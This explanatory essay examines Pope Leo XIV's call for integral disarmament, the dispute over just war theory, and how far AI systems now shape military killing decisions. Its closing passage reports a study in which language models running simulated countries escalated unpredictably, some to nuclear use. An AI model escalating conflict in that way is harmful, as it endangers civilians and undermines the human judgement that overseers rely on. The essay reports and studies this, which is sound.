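Leo made the demand practical in his message for Lent 2026, the season of fasting before Easter, by proposing a fast from certain kinds of speech. According to the summary in the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Message of Pope Leo XIV for Lent 2026* (2026), he asked people to avoid harsh words, rash judgement and slander. Glatz, in *Pope invites Catholics to 'disarm' language and build kindness, respect for Lent*, quotes his list of places to practise this, which includes families, friendships, work, social media, political debates and the media. A person can try this for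 a day and tell whether they have managed it, which is harder with most instructions about the heart.

Leo never defines a weaponized word, but his examples can be grouped. Some words turn a group into an enemy, for instance by rashly judging all its members or leading people to see only threats. Slander and disinformation do harm through falsehood, and Leo's demand that communicators search for truth excludes both. He is harshest about religious approval of war. In the peace message, he calls it a form of blasphemy to use religious language in political fights, bless nationalism or defend violence on religious grounds.

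Truthful warnings are the hard cases. A report that a neighbouring army is massing at the border also spreads a perception of threats, but it may be correct. Leo's address to the media suggests he would not want to silence such a report. He defends journalists who risk their lives to report on war, asks for the release of imprisoned journalists, and says that only informed people can make free choices. The test seems to be whether the speaker is trying to inform people or to make them hate. People can apply that test to their own speech, but it would be risky for a government to enforce, since officials could easily call an unwelcome report hateful.

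### What Leo asks of religions and schools

In the peace message, Leo asks believers to refute the religious justification of violence, above all by how they live. He also asks for prayer and dialogue between religions, and hopes every community will become a "house of peace" where people learn to defuse hostility and practise justice and forgiveness. He extends this to non-believers, saying that "right reason" also teaches people to look beyond ties of blood and ethnicity.

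Leo had given the reasoning in September 2025, in an address on human fraternity that the Holy See (2025) published in Italian. He said that recognising someone as a brother or sister means giving up the fiction of being an only child, and also the logic of business partners, who stay together only out of self-interest. He also said that some of the later and more mature texts of the Bible describe a fraternity wider than one people, and that the creation stories give all peoples, "even enemies", a common origin.

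The largest recent attempt to put this into practice was a three-day meeting in Assisi on the theme "Unarmed and Disarming Peace". It ended on 27 October 2026, forty years after John Paul II's day of prayer there. Famiglia Cristiana's *Il Papa il 27 ottobre ad Assisi per i 40 anni* had announced 384 participants from 53 countries. According to headlines at Independent Catholic News (2026), Leo had planned to go but stayed away to recover from surgery. He sent a video message instead.

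In *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to the Participants*, Leo XIV (2026) says that the spirit of Assisi requires people to reject any religious justification of war. He says, "There is no such thing as a holy war: only peace is holy," and quotes *Magnifica Humanitas* 223, which says that to fight in the name of religion is to attack religion itself. He also asks religious leaders to help replace the language of arrogance with one of negotiation and understanding. He admits that prayer may look weak beside the powers of the world, but insists that it is never in vain.

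The leaders closed with a joint appeal, reported in TRG Media's *Da Assisi appello perché il mondo 'non ceda alla logica della guerra'*. They warned that either humanity will end wars or wars will end humanity, and they asked for the money spent on arms to go to water, food, schools and medical care. AI appears only once in the reported text, last in a list of shared dangers that also includes pandemics, migration and nuclear risk. Their final plea was to free the world from the "nuclear nightmare". They also recalled the fall of the Berlin Wall and the reduction of nuclear arsenals since 1986, and said they had experienced the historical force of prayer. The appeal gives no evidence that prayer or their meetings caused either change.

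Religious leaders had dealt with AI more directly at Hiroshima in July 2024, when Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched this declaration in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. Its six principles, which include transparency, inclusion and reliability, do not mention weapons, so signing it does not by itself commit anyone to a ban on them. In a message to the meeting, Francis asked the leaders to remind the world of the need to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately to ban them. Religions for Peace, the interfaith network, has since discussed these weapons in its dialogues, but the Assisi appeal, as reported two years after the Hiroshima meeting, made no demand about them.

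### Can attitudes change this way?

Leo's programme assumes that meeting others and learning about them makes people less hostile. Psychologists have tested a version of this idea, called the contact hypothesis, since the 1950s. It holds that people from different groups become less prejudiced when they meet, especially as equals with a shared goal.

In *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies covering more than 250,000 people. More contact between groups was associated with less prejudice, but the relationship was modest. The average correlation was about −0.21, which means contact accounts for roughly 4% of the differences in prejudice between people. Most of the studies were not experiments, so some of the link may exist because tolerant people seek out contact.

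Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green dealt with that problem in *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019) by keeping only studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. They found just 27. On average, contact reduced prejudice by about 0.39 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the typical participant ended up less prejudiced than about 65% of the comparison group. Effects on racial and ethnic prejudice were weaker, and none of the experiments tested those prejudices in people over 25, the age group that includes nearly all generals and ministers.

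There is some evidence that a short course can have a lasting effect during a conflict. Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage (2005) studied young Sri Lankans who had attended a four-day peace workshop with members of other ethnic groups. A year later, the participants showed more empathy for the other side than two comparison groups did, and gave more money to help its poor children. The researchers did not assign people to the workshop at random, though one comparison group was made up of people who had missed it because of budget cuts. Full-scale civil war returned to Sri Lanka in 2006 and ended in 2009 with a military victory.

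Salma Mousa's *Building Social Cohesion between Christians and Muslims through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (2020) reports an experiment in northern Iraq that is closer to what Leo has in mind. She randomly assigned Christians displaced by the Islamic State to all-Christian football teams or to teams with Muslim players. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not noticeably more willing to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, and their general attitudes towards Muslims did not consistently improve.

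Leo expects people's hearts to change first and their conduct to follow. In Mousa's league, the players' conduct changed but their attitudes hardly did, perhaps because they shared a team and wanted to win. This is a problem for the idea that conversion has to come first, but it offers some encouragement to anyone who wants to begin with shared institutions and rules.

These studies measured how students, young people and footballers felt about another group or behaved around its members. None examined defence decisions, and a government can keep buying armed drones while its citizens come to think better of their neighbours. The studies also do not test John XXIII's stronger claim that disarmament is impossible without inner change. They show that attitudes can soften, but not whether states could disarm without that change.

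## Does integral disarmament rule out armed self-defence?

Integral disarmament does not rule out armed self-defence. The Catholic Church still teaches that a state may defend itself by force, and Leo XIV upheld that right in the same sentence of *Magnifica Humanitas* in which he called "just war" theory outdated. A government can therefore keep an army while it waits for its neighbours to have a change of heart. Catholics disagree about how much force the right to self-defence permits, which affects what a country under attack may do with AI.

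### The conditions for legitimate defence

Legitimate defence is the Catholic term for armed force that the Church permits, under strict conditions, against aggression. The Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching that John Paul II issued in 1992, lists the conditions in paragraph 2309. A government has to meet all four at once:

- The damage that the aggressor inflicts must be lasting, grave and certain.
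- All other ways of stopping it must have proved impractical or ineffective.
- There must be serious prospects of success.
- The use of arms must not cause worse evils than the one it removes.

The Catechism adds that the power of modern weapons weighs heavily in judging whether the fourth condition is met. It leaves the judgement to those responsible for the common good, which in practice means governments. The third condition requires serious prospects of success, so Aleteia's summary of it as a "guarantee of success" is too strong. Some small countries have serious prospects against a large one, but few could guarantee success.

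The Second Vatican Council had already distinguished military action for "the just defense of the people" from seeking to subjugate other nations, in a passage quoted in National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* The Catechism also says, in paragraph 2265, that defence can be a grave duty for someone responsible for the lives of others. A person may choose not to resist an attacker, but a government that did the same might be failing its citizens.

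Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, followed Augustine in accepting wars that avenge a wrong, whereas paragraph 2309 covers only stopping an aggressor. Yet the same paragraph lists its four conditions as the traditional elements of "what is called the 'just war' doctrine". Leo's sentence is therefore hard to interpret, because the theory he calls outdated seems to contain the rules for the defence he still allows.

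### What paragraph 192 changes

Pope Francis came close to Leo's position in his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*. In paragraph 258 he wrote that governments can easily choose war on humanitarian, defensive or precautionary excuses, and that new technologies have given war an uncontrollable power over civilians. He argued that war's risks will probably always exceed its supposed benefits, so it is "very difficult nowadays" to invoke the old criteria for a just war. In a footnote he said that Augustine's concept of just war is one "we no longer uphold in our own day". But he did not withdraw the Catechism's conditions. He warned against reading them too broadly, for instance to excuse preventive attacks.

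In paragraph 192 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo says it is important to "reaffirm" that just war theory is now outdated. The verb suggests he does not think he is saying anything new. In Catholic News Service's *What Pope Leo thinks about 'just war' theory*, the theologian Anna Rowlands also reads the paragraph as continuing earlier papal teaching. Leo objects that people have too often used the theory to justify any kind of war. He says dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness are more effective, and that the use of force always has disastrous consequences for civilians. But he says all this "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". In the extracts reproduced by CCJR (2026), an association of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, a note to the paragraph repeats Francis's words about the Catechism's "rigorous conditions".

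The texts are easiest to reconcile if Leo rejects the theory as a way of calling wars just but keeps its conditions as limits on defence. This fits *Pacem in Terris*, where John XXIII found it almost impossible to think of war as an instrument of justice in the atomic age. On this reading, a country may stop an invasion, but it may not go to war to punish an old injury or remove a threat that has not yet appeared.

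This interpretation has two difficulties. If Leo keeps all four conditions, he keeps most of what modern Catholics mean by just war theory, and "outdated" is a strong word if little more than the name has changed. The phrase "self-defense in the strictest sense" may also exclude cases that the Catechism seems to allow. Paragraph 2309 refers to damage to a nation "or community of nations", which gives other countries a reason to help a victim. Poland and Germany were not defending themselves in the strictest sense when they sent weapons to Ukraine. Leo does not say whether a country may use force to protect another country's people.

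### The dispute over the paragraph

When the encyclical came out on 25 May 2026, Cardinal Michael Czerny told reporters that "one cannot talk about just war" but that the right to self-defence remains, according to *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war*. He preferred the term "just defence".

The cardinals discussed the question at a meeting with Leo in June. The Catholic Herald (2026) reports that their invitation letter indicated they would discuss how to reaffirm paragraph 192, wording that presupposed their agreement with it. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine department, introduced the session. National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Closes Consistory* says he described just-war theory as outdated in practice and presented the encyclical as requiring a far stricter understanding of legitimate defence. Catholic Culture's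 *DDF prefect condemns just-war justifications for preventive wars* reports that he accused leaders of starting preventive wars over "unproven preparatory actions for external aggression". He named Gaza, Lebanon and Ukraine, and said that destroying entire cities cannot be proportionate defence.

Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington gave the clearest reason for dropping just war theory. In Catholic News Service's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory*, he says the theory was meant to restrain war but has become "a very elastic set of criteria that can easily be manipulated by governments". He thinks no war is just, but that military force is sometimes morally legitimate and the Church still has to explain when. Catholic Connect's *First day of extraordinary consistory highlights peace dialogue and unity* (2026) likewise reports cardinals urging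 the Church to affirm a right to proportionate self-defence instead. Several proposed a joint statement in support of Leo. Cardinal Tarcisio Isao Kikuchi of Tokyo told Catholic News Service that they dropped the idea because not every cardinal was present.

By September, McElroy, in *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, was welcoming the move of nonviolence and peace-building towards the centre of Catholic teaching. Hunter (2026), in *7 reasons to consider moving on from Just War Theory*, urged readers to take the pope's judgement seriously. The National Catholic Reporter's editorial *Pope Leo XIV says just war theory outdated* also supported Leo, but added that the theory's questions about last resort, civilians and proportionate harm had never been foolish.

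Other Catholics defend the theory itself. National Catholic Reporter's *Why we can't toss aside just war theory* replies to McElroy that it is "structured as an attempt to avoid war", so calling it an endorsement of war reverses its purpose. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* sees Leo, a member of the Augustinian order, as departing from Augustine and almost two millennia of Church history. Lugo (2026), in *¿Desactualizada u obsoleta?*, calls the declaration bold and asks in his title whether the theory is outdated or obsolete. The Church could update an outdated theory but would have to replace an obsolete one.

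A third group thinks both sides have misread the pope. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* argues that the encyclical uses just war criteria in its own analysis of technology, and attributes the same view to the philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser. Paragraph 197 supports them. In it, Leo objects that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", which violates the principle that armed force should be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. Last resort is one of just war theory's best-known tests, so his objection relies on at least part of the theory.

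McElroy is right that governments stretch just war theory, but renaming it will not stop them, because they can claim self-defence instead. Fernández told the cardinals that the notion of legitimate defence needs clarifying, and Aleteia reports that he thinks it too has become a pretext. A stricter test would help only if someone other than the government at war applied it, but the Catechism leaves that judgement to governments.

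American politicians had already used just war theory against Leo before the encyclical appeared. He had angered President Donald Trump by criticising the United States' war against Iran, and had said that God is never on the side of those who drop bombs. In America Magazine's *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, Winright (2026) writes that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson both replied by invoking the theory without attending to its principles. Bishop James Massa, who chairs the American bishops' committee on doctrine, defended Leo in USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Chairman on Doctrine Issues Clarification on Just War Theory*, saying that the pope's comments on war carefully drew on a thousand years of just war teaching. Leo then called the theory outdated, which made that defence harder to use.

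In November, Vatican officials still spoke differently about just-war theory. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's equivalent of a foreign minister, asked for the doctrine to be reformulated rather than abandoned and warned of a "dangerous pacifism", according to InfoVaticana's *Gallagher defiende la doctrina de la guerra justa* (2026). A week later, Czerny told an audience in Sofia that Leo considers the theory outdated, as InfoVaticana's *León XIV considera superada la teoría de la guerra justa* (2026) reports. Both men accept armed defence, so they differ less than their words suggest. Gallagher seems to worry that dropping the doctrine will lead people to think all defence is wrong, and Czerny that keeping it will lead them to think aggression is right. The Church has not published the "successor theory" that the journalist Luis Parrales, quoted in Mathis's *Is the Catholic Church's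 just-war theory obsolete?* (2026), says it now has to create.

### Deterrence and military spending

A right to fight off an attack does not automatically include a right to deter one. Deterrence means preventing attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return, and with nuclear weapons that harm would fall mostly on civilians.

In June 1982 John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided states treated it as a step towards progressive disarmament and not as an end in itself. He added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum, which always carried a real danger of explosion. Gallagher still describes John Paul II's acceptance of deterrence as provisional in an interview with the Italian Catholic agency SIR.

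In 2017, a quarter of a century after the Cold War, the nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals. At the Vatican symposium on integral disarmament that November, Francis condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession", partly because a weapon might go off by accident. A government can therefore no longer defend its arsenal to the Church by saying that it hopes never to use it.

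In the part of *Magnifica Humanitas* headed "Force without limits", which includes paragraph 194, Leo XIV laments rearmament and the failure of efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals. He is more explicit about deterrence in his peace message for 2026, where he says that the idea of deterrence by military might, "especially nuclear deterrence", rests on an irrational situation in which countries fear and try to dominate one another instead of relying on law and trust.

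The word "especially" extends his criticism to conventional forces. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that the attack will fail. Any army that can repel an invasion also deters by denial, whether or not its government intends it to, so Leo cannot consistently allow armed defence and forbid deterrence by denial. He more likely means that states should not treat deterrence as the foundation of peace, as John said of the balance of arms.

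In the same message, Leo cites a rise in military spending to $2,718 billion in 2024, which was 2.5% of the world's economic output. He says the rise confirms the trend of the previous ten years, and that the confrontational logic behind it goes "far beyond the principle of legitimate defense". The total alone cannot show this, because it includes spending by both attackers and the countries they attack. The Stockholm institute that compiled the figure estimated that in 2024 Ukraine spent about 34% of its output on its armed forces, the highest share in the world, and Russia about 7%. A Catholic who accepts paragraph 2309 could hardly criticise both countries for the same reason.

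### Must a country under attack do without AI weapons?

Ukraine is the hardest current case for Leo's position. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of drones, including one that hit a residential building in Lviv on 24 March 2026. Ukraine relies on its own drones to hold the front against a larger army and to shoot down Russian drones. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, so Ukrainian engineers have added software that can keep a drone on its target after the link fails, though the degree of autonomy varies by model.

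If Ukraine gave up such weapons on principle while Russia kept them, more Ukrainian soldiers and civilians would probably die, and Russia might win. A critic could then use the Catechism against the pope. If defence is a grave duty for those responsible for others, a government that refuses an effective weapon abandons the people it has to protect. It also reduces its chances of success, which are one of the four conditions, and so weakens its moral case for resisting at all.

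Arocho Esteves (2026) reports that Gallagher, in Moscow in August 2026, urged Russia to end the war and said that "the conflict cannot be resolved by military means". He may be right about how the war will end, but his statement does not answer this critic, because a commander in Kharkiv still has to decide what to do about the drones arriving tonight.

One reply is that integral disarmament never required one side to disarm alone. John XXIII wanted states to reduce their weapons simultaneously and under effective control, so a country may keep what it needs until its adversary agrees to the same limits. This answers the charge that disarmament would abandon countries under attack, but it also delays disarmament. Russia has no obvious reason to accept limits on weapons that help it, and Ukrainians have reason to distrust promises. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads it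 had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain undertook to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine had not given up a working deterrent, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, but few governments will want to follow its example. The case also supports John's view that disarmament must address hostility as well as weapons, since the agreement removed only the weapons.

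Another reply is to build AI for defence only. A machine that shoots down unmanned drones does not target people, and it may save a block of flats. Catholic teaching gives little reason to object to that. Air defences can still kill people by mistake, as in 2003, when American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. Interceptors also cannot retake a town or stop infantry, so Ukraine would need other weapons too.

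The most useful reply is to limit what people hand over to machines and leave other military uses of AI open. Leo's text supports this. In paragraph 197 he asks for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on the development and use of AI in warfare, which would make no sense if he thought all such use was wrong. Later in the chapter he rules out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". According to InfoVaticana, Czerny explained in Sofia that people must be able to identify who is responsible for an attack, that whoever decides must have time to judge, and that forces must protect civilians and what they need to survive. Under these rules Ukraine could use AI to navigate without a signal, detect incoming drones and sort through aerial video. A pilot could also choose a particular tank and let software steer the drone through the last few hundred metres,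 provided the pilot had properly judged the target.

This answers most of the objection, because most of what AI now does for a defender does not require it to choose whom to kill. The objection is harder to answer if an aggressor sends swarms of machines that pick their own human targets, because a defender who insists on human judgement may then respond too slowly and lose lives. Czerny accepts the principle behind taking that risk when he says that speed and efficiency cannot dictate an irreversible decision.

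Catholic teaching has always accepted that moral limits can make defence harder. The duty to protect one's people does not permit a government to bomb an enemy city into rubble, even if that would shorten the war. But the comparison with AI weapons holds only if letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself, as deliberately killing civilians is. If it is wrong only because today's systems make mistakes, a better system or a desperate enough situation could make it permissible.

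### Is the idea pacifist?

John, Francis and Leo all leave room for armed defence, so integral disarmament is not pacifism in the strict sense, which holds that war is always wrong. Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War* makes the same distinction about Catholic doctrine generally, which starts from a presumption against war but allows defensive force in exceptional situations.

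John's goal of integral disarmament would become pacifist if someone read it as requiring a state to give up its weapons immediately, whatever its enemies did. New Daily Compass' *War is evil but Catholic pacifism exacerbates it* attacks a position like this, quoting the Second Vatican Council's warning that the threat of war will hang over sinful people until Christ returns. The criticism is fair against anyone who expects good will alone to abolish war, but it has less force against John, who asked for inspections.

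Leo comes closest to a milder view that philosophers call contingent pacifism. It accepts that a war could be justified in principle, but holds that modern wars almost never are, because of what they do to civilians. Francis made a similar claim, that the risks of war will probably always outweigh its benefits. In his peace message, Leo also regrets that people might now see it as a fault "not to react to attacks", a line that a Ukrainian could reasonably find troubling. But neither pope has told a country under invasion to stop fighting, and as long as the right of self-defence stands, their teaching limits war very strictly but does not ban it.

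The Church leaves individuals free to renounce armed self-defence. Paragraph 2306 of the Catechism praises people who renounce violence, provided they do so without harming the rights and obligations of others. Christian de Chergé could refuse weapons for himself at Tibhirine, but a defence minister who refused them for a whole country would be making that choice for millions of people who had not agreed to it.

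## How much of the decision to kill is now left to machines?

Machines now do much of the work that leads up to a killing, but in most documented cases a person still approves the attack. According to several sources, armies have already used weapons that pick targets without anyone's approval, but the public evidence is limited.

Leo XIV describes a trend, using *sempre più* ("more and more") in the Italian text of his address. As he words it, technological advances, rather than generals or ministers, are handing decisions to machines. Testing this claim requires looking at who does what during an attack, because the person who gives the final order may know only what software has shown them.

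### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack up in different ways, but most versions include these six steps.

| Step | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search satellite images, drone video and phone traffic for anything unusual | Decide where to look |
| Identify | Match a phone to a name, translate messages, label objects, score how likely someone is to be a fighter | Check the evidence, if they have time |
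| Choose | Rank targets, suggest a weapon | Set priorities and decide how much civilian harm to accept |
| Approve | Assemble the file, estimate the damage | Say yes or no |
| Strike | Steer the weapon and hold it on the target | Launch it, and sometimes call it off |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Find out who died |

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story, follows a similar sequence through a fictional attack. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, made it with the AI Now Institute, which studies AI in the public interest. The institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026) describes the project as showing how armies offload life-and-death decisions to "flawed technologies", so the story is advocacy as well as explanation.

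In the story, a phone enters an area that an army is watching. Software translates a text message from it as "launching soon", then matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program uses his calls, his online contacts and camera footage to rate how likely he is to belong to the enemy army. He scores seven out of ten, which is enough to classify him as a member. The analyst can't read the dialect, has no translator on duty and gets three minutes to review the file. The analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the score.

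People approve every important step in this story, but almost everything they know about Christo comes from software. If the translation is wrong, the approval will be wrong too, however careful the analyst is.

### Automatic defence against missiles

Ships and bases have used automatic defences for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. A missile flying just above the waves may leave only seconds to react, too few for a person to approve each shot. In his book *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such defences.

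The crew of an air-defence system decides when to switch it on and can switch it off. Its targets are normally missiles, rockets or drones, so it rarely has to distinguish a soldier from a civilian. It can still kill people by mistake, as American Patriot batteries did in Iraq in 2003.

People make the same kind of mistake without automatic fire. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recalls that investigators blamed the overwhelmed crew. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members misread it and reported that the aircraft was descending, so more human involvement would not have helped.

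### Targeting software in Gaza

The Israeli army confirms that it uses a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to produce targets quickly. The system mainly proposes buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that it had generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

The reports about Lavender, a system that marks people as possible targets, are more disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, based on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They also said the army had checked a sample, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then let officers rely on its lists. One officer said he spent about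 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. If the 10% error rate held across a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the tool exists but disagree about how much officers depended on it. Outsiders can't settle this, because the army has not published the system's records. The similar accounts from six officers are serious evidence, though those officers may not have seen how every unit worked.

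Abraham's sources also said that commanders had accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that an order from the first day of the war set a similar limit of 20, and the army acknowledged that its rules had changed. People set that limit, so better software would not have lowered it.

### American operations before the Iran war

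The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video for people and vehicles. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to show that American forces took the software to Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December. Google left the project in 2018 after protests about its role, and the data company Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sources on one screen.

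One early case shows how much the first step, detecting a target, can affect a decision to kill. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. He might never have considered that vehicle without the software. The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

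*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published in The Intercept, reports that harm to civilians in Somalia rose after Maven arrived. It finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that the system reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a good reason to doubt the advocates, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the deaths. President Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and the number of strikes the US military announced there rose from 35 that year to 63 in 2019. The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes Maven supported.

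### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes the first figure, and AI's role in it, to The Washington Post. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help leaders decide faster than the enemy could react.

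A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more attention than that, because many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared part of the list long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small", which makes meaningful human control harder. The Pentagon has not released figures that would let others check this.

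On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission that counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike on an Iranian primary school, so the known details come from officials who spoke to the press. The fullest summary is a Chinese state television report relaying American coverage, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网). American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images showed that its use had changed, and by 2018 they showed colourful walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but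 recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, though this was not a finding of the inquiry. Erfan (2026) overstates the case in his headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, since his article also lists old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts among the causes.

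If the leaks are accurate, people involved in the Minab strike relied on software for a check that nobody had assigned to it. Someone could have approved the strike in good faith without having real control over it, because the crucial fact was in another database. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

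### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Most of the AI in Ukrainian attack drones is terminal guidance, the software that keeps a drone on its target once jamming has cut the radio link. The software carries out the strike, but the pilot still chooses the target. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Armies want it because of this improvement. She also found that Ukraine was not yet regularly using fully autonomous weapons.

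Ukraine's security service described a similar arrangement after its raid on Russian airbases in June 2025. It said some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, then struck the aircraft the service had assigned to them.

A few reports go further:

- In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, among others, against retreating fighters, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the drone had chosen a target itself or killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve attacks.
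- In 2023 the Ukrainian developer of the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that it had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. Nobody outside has confirmed this.
- In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone can search for and select targets on its own. It had examined captured parts, which can reveal what a drone is capable of but not always how its crew used it. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising Russian weapons.

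Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. It attacks equipment, but the radar's crew may be sitting beside it. In a joint statement in August 2026, which Silverman quotes, António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned that the world is "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans. They seem to think this has not happened yet.

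### Does approval amount to control?

Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, because AI shortens the time anyone has to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony was expert opinion, but psychologists have also run experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when there are signs that it is wrong.

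Some of the best evidence from working professionals comes from police forensics. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) studied 23 fingerprint examiners, who compare a print from a crime scene with a list of candidates ranked by a computer. The researchers secretly changed the order of some lists and included them in the examiners' normal casework. Although the examiners were trained and not working under fire, over some 55,000 comparisons they were more likely to declare a false match near the top of a list, even when the right print was further down. They were also more likely to miss the right print when it was low on the list.

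Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a military decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. More than 500 people, mostly students and online volunteers, looked at brief images in a simulated drone mission and judged whether each showed an enemy or civilians. They then received random advice from a robot or AI before deciding whether to fire. When the advice contradicted them, they changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. No lives were at stake, and trained officers might have resisted the advice better.

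Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among people who knew more. Training may therefore help, though a short introductory course might make people trust AI too much. This sample was also civilian.

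None of these studies tested targeting officers using their own software in a war, but they make it hard to assume that the person giving final approval will catch a machine's mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the result afterwards. An army that skips this check can't know how often its approvals are wrong.

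### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have studied how language models, the technology behind chatbots, would behave as advisers or leaders in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Many simulations turned into arms races, and a few ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

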